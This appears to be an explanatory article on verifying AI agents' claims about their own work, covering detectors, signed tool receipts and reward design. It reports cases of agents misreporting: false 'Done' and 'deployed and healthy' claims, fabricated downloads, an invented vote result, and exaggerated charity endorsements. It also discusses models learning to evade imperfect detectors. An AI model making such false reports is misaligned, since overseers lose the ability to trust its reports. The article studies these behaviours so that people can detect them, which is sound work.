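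The researchers also sorted 339 such claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved. Others misreported a count or a test result, credited work to the wrong place or version, or gave an unsupported technical explanation.

Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the developer's proposed change still lacked them. Another agent reported that a new version was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had tested the old version. A typed claim with fields for the repository and the version would have made both errors easier to find.

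Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log. For comparison, they gave the same model the same report and log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| Method | False or unsupported claims found | Supported claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 of 484 (87%) | 42 of 1,872 (2.2%) |
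| Simple question | 289 of 484 (60%) | 78 of 1,872 (4.2%) |

About 91% of FaithDetector's alarms were correct in this sample, where about one claim in five was false or unsupported. As with other checks, that percentage would be lower for an agent that rarely makes such claims.

Some errors depend on how much proof the detector requires. One agent reported that installing some packages had created a file that such an installation normally creates. FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterward. The researchers had accepted the claim, so they counted this as a false alarm.

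### Signed records of tool calls

A log is good evidence only if the agent cannot write the entries itself. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents built on 11 older models, using 200 tasks with broken tools, missing files or misleading files. When agents could not open the file they needed, those built on GPT-4.1 failed to report the problem in 27.5% of cases, and those built on Kimi-k2 in 97.5%. Some agents that could not download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download. A program that only checked whether the file existed would have accepted it.

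Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a record that an agent cannot forge in this way:

1. The model asks for a tool, such as an email search, and separate software runs it.
2. That software writes a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts such as the senders' names. The receipt also contains hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the input and output. The software signs it with a key that the model does not have.
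3. The model writes its answer. It labels each claim as a tool result, an inference, a statement from an outside source or a report that nothing was found, and cites the receipt that supports it.
4. A program compares the claims with the receipts. If the search returned three emails and the answer mentions five, the program flags the difference.

A vehicle signs its own statement, so the signature shows only who made the statement. A receipt comes from software outside the agent's control, so it meets the conditions of separate control and separate channel. The receipt and the agent's answer may still be wrong for the same reason, because if the email search returns wrong results, both will contain them.

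Basu tested the system on 1,200 responses with deliberately inserted errors and 600 without. It detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses, and took about 12 milliseconds per response.

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
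| An inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

The six types of error were equally common, so the average of their rates should equal the overall rate, but the average is 87% and the overall rate is 91%. Basu also notes that real errors may be subtler than inserted ones. An inference is harder to catch than an invented tool call because the check depends partly on the model's own label, and a dishonest model could label everything as a tool result.

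Another weakness of the published receipt format is that the signature covers the hash of the tool's output but not the separate fields for the count and the key facts, which the program uses in its comparison. Anyone who could edit a stored receipt could therefore change those fields without invalidating the signature. Signing those fields too would fix this.

### Why a correct result does not make the report true

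An agent may make a false claim and later complete the job correctly. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from training a language model to use tools. The model had to deliver audio clips by an authorized route and report accurately on the delivery. In two attempts, it tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the request. The model apologized for the error in one attempt, but in the other it claimed to have "prepared and delivered the bundle". It later obtained permission and delivered the clips in both attempts, and both earned the full reward.

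The program that assigned the reward checked that the model had delivered the right clips with approval and had changed nothing else. It did not read the model's messages, so it could not distinguish the apology from the false claim.

The same could happen with the loading door. Suppose the agent reports at 22:00 that the door is closed, but it actually closes at 22:05. A check at 22:10 finds the door closed, although the guard skipped it while it was open because of the report. To test the report, the checker needs to know whether the door was closed at 22:00.

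The final state is a good basis for judging the work itself. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Veritas* that an agent can write that a booking is canceled without canceling it, and only the database shows whether it was canceled. The checkers their system generates therefore let the database overrule the conversation. They use the conversation only for things the database cannot show, and they declare a requirement unchecked if no evidence bears on it. The false delivery claim is one of the things the database cannot show, because the claim leaves no trace in the final state.

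The reward matters because it determines what the model learns. The training method in *EnvOpt* has the model attempt each task eight times and compares the rewards. In its usual form, the method calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage. Suppose four attempts succeed with a reward of 1 and four fail with a reward of 0. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every success has an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces a success that included a false delivery claim as much as an honest one. If all eight succeed, no attempt is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the differences between them.

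Training against this checker would therefore teach the model that the truth of its reports does not affect its reward. This would not directly teach it to make false claims, but the other effects of its reports could determine what it learns to say. For example, if a false claim kept a simulated user from asking questions and so made success more likely, training would favor the claim. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the model became less honest.

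A checker that reads only the report is worse, because it rewards the claim of success directly. Smyth and colleagues suggest that this may help explain their results, though they did not test it. They note that OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI later trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it skipped part of a long but possible task.

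Yang and colleagues warn that if an imperfect detector of false claims is added to the reward, the model may learn to evade it. Nobody has tested this with their detector, FaithDetector, but it missed 13% of the false or unsupported claims, and training could favor the kinds of claims it misses. A company that trains a model on one detector should therefore use different evidence to measure the model's honesty.

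Yang and colleagues propose scoring the work and the report separately. An evaluator would compare an exaggerated, an accurate and an overcautious report of the same work. All three should get the same score for the work, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. The test needs the overcautious report because an agent can avoid making false claims by reporting nothing.

### Other people's decisions, forecasts and reasons

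Existing records could refute some claims, but nobody checks the claims against them. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky describes agents, built on older models, that shared a group chat and had the goal of reducing poverty. They built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, then emailed charities about it. Heifer International declined in two separate replies. One agent told the others that the charity had declined but had also "validated" the tool. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

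The refusals were in the agents' own email, so a program with access to the messages could have caught the false claims. Counting how many agents repeated the claim would have made it look more credible, even though the agents had all seen the same misreading. In another case, o3 invented the result of a vote on whether it should remain the group's leader. Of the 13 votes, 9 were against it.

When a decision leaves no record, the checker has to ask the person who made it. If an agent reports that a supplier agreed to a price by phone, the supplier should confirm this directly to the checker, not through the agent. The answer may still be unclear, because a supplier who said that a price "sounds fine" may not have meant to accept an order.

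A checker can test the evidence for a forecast before it can test the result. If an agent reports that interest rates will rise, according to Reuters, Basu's system confirms only that the agent opened a Reuters page, and the forecast itself can't be checked until later. One wrong forecast proves little if the agent gave it a 70% chance, but many forecasts together can show whether the agent's probabilities are accurate. Out of 100 independent forecasts at 70%, about 70 should come true, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 4.6. If only 50 did, the agent was almost certainly overconfident. This record helps users decide how far to trust the agent's next forecast, but it comes too late for anyone who relied on the earlier ones.

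An agent's claims about its reasons are the hardest to check. Suppose it reports that it closed the loading door because the building was getting cold. If the log shows it had received no information about the temperature, that cannot have been its reason. If it had read a thermometer, the explanation is possible, but something else may have caused the decision. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' explanations left out what had influenced their answers.

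Engineers can test an agent's explanation of its action by replaying the situation with one detail changed. If the agent closes the door in 19 of 20 replays when the building is cold and in 19 of 20 when it is warm, the temperature probably has little effect on that decision. But the replays measure the agent's general tendency, so they cannot show for certain why it closed the door that night.
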